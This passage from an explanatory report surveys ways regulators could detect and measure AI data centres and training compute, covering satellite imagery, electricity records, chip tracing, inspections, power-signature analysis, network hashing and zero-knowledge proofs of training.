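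Because officials chose risky shipments to track, the share that went to China would exaggerate the overall smuggling rate. A random sample could measure that rate much better. If officials put trackers in 300 randomly chosen shipments and six went to China, the estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Epoch AI's range for the share of smuggling that investigators detect is much wider, from 10% to 80%. The sample would need to include enough of the largest shipments, though, because the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases alone account for most of the chips in the public allegations.

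## Finding and measuring data centres without relying on their owners

Timing a chip's replies can locate only a chip that somebody has registered, and a developer's compute figure covers only the training the developer declares. To find an undeclared data centre, a regulator needs evidence that doesn't come from the owner. Primary radar provides that kind of evidence for aircraft.

No single instrument does the equivalent job for compute. Satellites, electricity records, chip sales, employees and inspectors can each provide some evidence, and together they make a very large data centre hard to hide. Working out what its chips are doing is much harder and probably requires instruments inside the building.

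### What satellites detect

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky outdoor equipment to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce international AI agreements, concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW), or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The evidence for that threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every test site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

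Infrared images record heat, so they can help show whether a finished building is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. A government can refuse to let drones fly over its territory, but satellites need no permission.

### Epoch AI's catalogue

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of large AI data centres. Its researchers usually hear about a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases, then study satellite images of it and any permits they can find. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found recently cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They also found new Amazon and Microsoft data centres by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

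Epoch AI says the catalogue covers 99 sites with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. On 3 December 2026 those sites held an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated the share at 44% in September, across 86 sites. Most of the missing capacity probably isn't hidden, because the researchers concentrate on the largest recent sites, especially in the United States, and many smaller ones could add up to a lot of compute.

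To estimate a site's size, the researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and use manufacturers' specifications to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, close to the figure of about 212 MW implied by the towers' water flow, which was listed in a permit.

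Other estimates are less exact. Based on the specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where the researchers had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But they had used those other estimates to adjust the model, so errors at new sites could be larger. They think an estimate of the power available to the computers will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

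Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. The model once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, unrealistic for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, whose cooling is hard to analyse from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder for others to reproduce.

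### Comparing images with owners' statements

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight data-centre buildings. Crusoe built them, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from reports of the site's power and others from the cooling equipment or the number of chips. Epoch settled on 147 MW.

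The images were less helpful for showing when buildings began operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records that the third and fourth buildings looked complete on 24 March 2026. A month later, Oracle said that 200 MW was operational, which suggested that only the first two were running.

In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, the figure Crusoe had reported for the computing equipment. The match is reassuring, but both companies work on the same project and may have used the same plans. The agreement with the cooling estimate is better evidence because the researchers could count the cooling units themselves.

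### From power capacity to training compute

The power figure gives a rough number of chips. For a site like Abilene, Epoch AI assumes that total power capacity is 1.4 times the power available to the computing equipment:

147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW

Nvidia rates the B200 chips in these servers at about 1.2 kilowatts each. Other server parts and networking multiply that by about 1.74, so each chip needs roughly 2.1 kilowatts:

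105,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.1 kilowatts ≈ 50,000 chips per building

That agrees with the company's own figure of 50,000. Using the lowest and highest power estimates instead would give about 47,500 and 65,000.

The six buildings that Oracle says it has delivered would hold about 300,000 chips. Each can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in an 8-bit format, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. If every chip ran at full speed for the whole period, the total would be

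300,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the total falls to about 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating in November, which would raise the total to about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

These totals assume that all the chips work on one training run and that every chip is a B200, although Epoch AI thinks some are newer B300s. The chip type comes mainly from company statements, so the calculation still relies partly on self-reports.

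A limit this high is not much use for checking a model's reported compute. At 40% utilisation, the six buildings could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than five hours and California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about two days. A developer that used the site for months could declare almost any plausible total without exceeding the site's capacity. Satellite images therefore couldn't test Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They are more useful for showing regulators who has enough chips to cross a threshold, and therefore whom to ask.

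### A running site could be doing anything

Researchers can sometimes tell from a satellite image that a data centre is operating. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, the evidence included coloured blurs on the cooling fans, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Some satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears as a coloured blur. The researchers also looked for parked cars and for water vapour above the cooling towers.

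Horinger had an estimated 170 MW of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion from power to chips relied partly on company disclosures and a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area's server racks. Without those reports, the estimate would have been more uncertain.

A turning fan shows that the building is producing heat, but training a model and answering users' questions both produce heat. Epoch AI says that data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average. It also says that the buildings on a site may not be networked together. If they aren't, a developer may not be able to use all the chips efficiently for one training run. Companies also rent computing power from one another under secret agreements, so knowing who owns a data centre may not reveal who is using it.

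An idle site is easier to identify than a training run. If the fans are motionless in repeated images, or the electricity supply is too small, the chips probably aren't doing much. But occasional images show little of what happened between them.

### Electricity records

Electricity meters can detect much smaller sites than satellites can, because AI chips often run day and night, while most businesses close at night. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes use.

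Steady electricity use can be another sign of a data centre. A typical business's average load is about half its peak, while a group of chips in constant use stays close to its peak. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six whose average load was usually above 90% of the peak. The sample wasn't representative, but a national model of commercial buildings also contained almost no such buildings. A utility could list the customers with unusually steady loads and send someone to look.

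Utilities have already used electricity data to find cannabis growers. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers with high average loads, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued over the practice. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount that customers' meters recorded, which helped it find the thefts and eventually cut them by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips.

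These cases show that utilities can find loads of this size, but nobody involved was looking for AI chips. Parshall's estimates also cover only grid electricity in the United States. They assume that the authorities can trust the data, and a foreign government might never see the records.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters and chip factories draw large, steady amounts of power, as AI data centres do. Inspectors can therefore use electricity records to choose which sites to visit, but they can rarely tell from the records what they will find there.

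### Sales records, employees and inspectors

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips or their key parts, so analysts can estimate how many exist and then look for the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

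That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably smaller because the missing chips are likely scattered among many owners and some may be broken or in storage. Even when the owner is known, sales records don't necessarily show which building the chips are in.

Employees may know what the chips are doing, which images can't show. A large site also needs many workers, and about 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But most construction workers have no reason to know which models a developer will train there, and smaller sites employ fewer people who might come forward.

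Inspectors can count a data centre's chips, check serial numbers and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that governments could start physical inspections immediately, without new technology. The difficulty is getting permission to enter.

Inspectors don't have to visit every suspicious building. If they choose a fraction f of the candidates at random, and k of the candidates contain undeclared chips, then approximately

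chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose a regulator has 235,000 candidate buildings, the largest group in Parshall's main estimates, and 130 of them contain undeclared chips. Visiting about 2,700 buildings a year for two years would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130. If only 13 contained them, the regulator would need about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. The American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the larger programme is imaginable, though expensive. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise the chips when they visit the right building.

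### Instruments at declared sites

Once a developer has declared a site, a regulator or another government could install its own instruments there. Unlike remote sensing, this requires the owner to grant access, but the measurements don't depend on the owner's honesty if the owner can't tamper with the equipment.

A power meter might distinguish training from other work. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which makes the site's power use rise and fall about once a second. Power use is less regular when the chips are serving users, because requests arrive at different times.

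Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed software to find this rhythm and tested it on simulated power data. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a main training run. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a site checked every five minutes. Combining a day's recordings worked better, catching at least 87% of runs even against the most effective concealment the researchers tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

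Nobody has yet shown that this works at a real data centre. Some other kinds of computing also produce the regular rhythm that the meter detects. Kimpson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. But that probe measured the chip's power directly and sampled it about a million times as often as a meter for a whole building would.

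Another proposal is to record everything that enters or leaves the data centre through its network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. If the inspector later asks about a particular period, the developer sends the data from that period to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the hashes and that the declared work would have produced those data.

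This arrangement protects the developer's secrets and makes it hard to rewrite the record afterwards. Optical splitters let both sides check what the device sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors. This is still only a design, and the researchers think a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration. Inspectors would also have to make sure all the traffic passed through the device. The device could prevent a developer from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the building, but it wouldn't directly stop the work.

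### Proving a training run mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data it used. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained a model the way it declared while keeping the model and the training text secret.

Only some proofs about an AI model would help a regulator check its training compute. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a model produced a particular output, proofs that each training step followed the declared method, and proofs of a narrower property of the training. For example, a developer could prove that a finished model reaches a claimed score on an auditor's examples. That would take much less computation than proving every step, but it wouldn't show how much compute the developer used.

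Researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs only for small parts of what frontier training would require. The largest results listed in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) are far from a complete training run.

| What the proof covers | Size reached |
|---|---|
| One pass through a language model, without training | 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes |
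| One fine-tuning step that changes only a small added part of the model | 13 billion parameters, in about 250 seconds |
| Full training of an image-type network | Tens of millions of parameters |
| A complete frontier pre-training run | Not demonstrated |

At 250 seconds a step, proving a million training steps one after another would take almost eight years. This estimate assumes a model about one-thirtieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a much simpler kind of training.

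*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a newer method for proving language model training runs and estimates how long it would take for 14 model configurations. The researchers timed the individual operations on synthetic data and added up the results according to each model's size. These estimates are useful for comparing running times, but they don't come from proving a real training run from start to finish.

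Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working system for frontier pre-training is possible within about 36 months. Under their plan, the developer would publish hashes of its data, starting model and method before training, then publish more hashes during the run. An auditor would choose steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that those steps followed the declared method. Checking a sample would take less work than proving every step.

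The researchers estimate that their plan would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, compared with a 500,000-fold increase in an earlier estimate for existing methods. The largest added cost comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. The researchers measured this cost on a model with 7 billion parameters, using eight chips, and extrapolated to a frontier run. The plan still has 13 unsolved research and engineering problems, and it doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

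The plan includes a network tap that the auditor controls, because a developer could otherwise publish consistent hashes for a training run that never happened. Even a perfect mathematical proof needs some physical evidence linking it to the chips.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises many of these ideas into six layers. Each could provide separate evidence that a country is following an agreement, so if one fails, the others may still work.

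| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip did | Governments may not trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Activity to compare with the declared work | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
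| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Too few may come forward |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources and intercepted communications | Other governments can't easily check the findings |

The layers based on people could start soonest. The hardware-based layers could give much more detail, but Baker and colleagues think these could probably be circumvented until researchers solve several problems and test the equipment thoroughly.

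Combining the layers lets a verifier account for all the chips' time. Suppose a site's 10,000 chips were available for 100 days, or one million chip-days in total. The developer declares work that used 900,000 of them. Inspectors could rerun a sample of that work to check whether the declared figure is realistic, and power readings could show whether the chips were idle for the other 100,000 chip-days. If they weren't idle, the developer would have to explain what the chips were doing, and interviews might help test the explanation.

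This accounting covers only known sites. Verifying an agreement would also require showing that nobody was hiding other sites, which would depend more on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

### Could a data centre stay hidden?

Researchers broadly agree that the largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI argues that their size makes the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, a poor analogy for AI development. But Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners are trying to conceal them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

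A site in that range with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could supply about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, seven times the EU's threshold. Spreading training over many small sites would make detection even harder.

Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites, partly because he expects less of the electricity data. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the data could distinguish an AI site from other heavy users, while Parshall uses the data to produce a list short enough for inspectors to check. His approach looks promising in a country whose government and utilities cooperate, but Koopmanschap and Barten's caution seems more justified when one government is looking for sites on a rival's territory.

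Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for secret data centres. If every new chip entered a monitored site, governments would mainly have to find the chips that were already missing when an agreement began. That could still be difficult, because many chips have no known owner.

None of these approaches is likely to cover military and intelligence sites well. Satellites can photograph a military base, but the kinds of permits, company announcements and customer records that help identify a commercial data centre may be secret for a military one. Governments are also unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors or network taps at these sites. If an agreement exempted military sites, it would at least need a confidential count of their chips, as aviation regulators need a record of which aircraft use an exemption.
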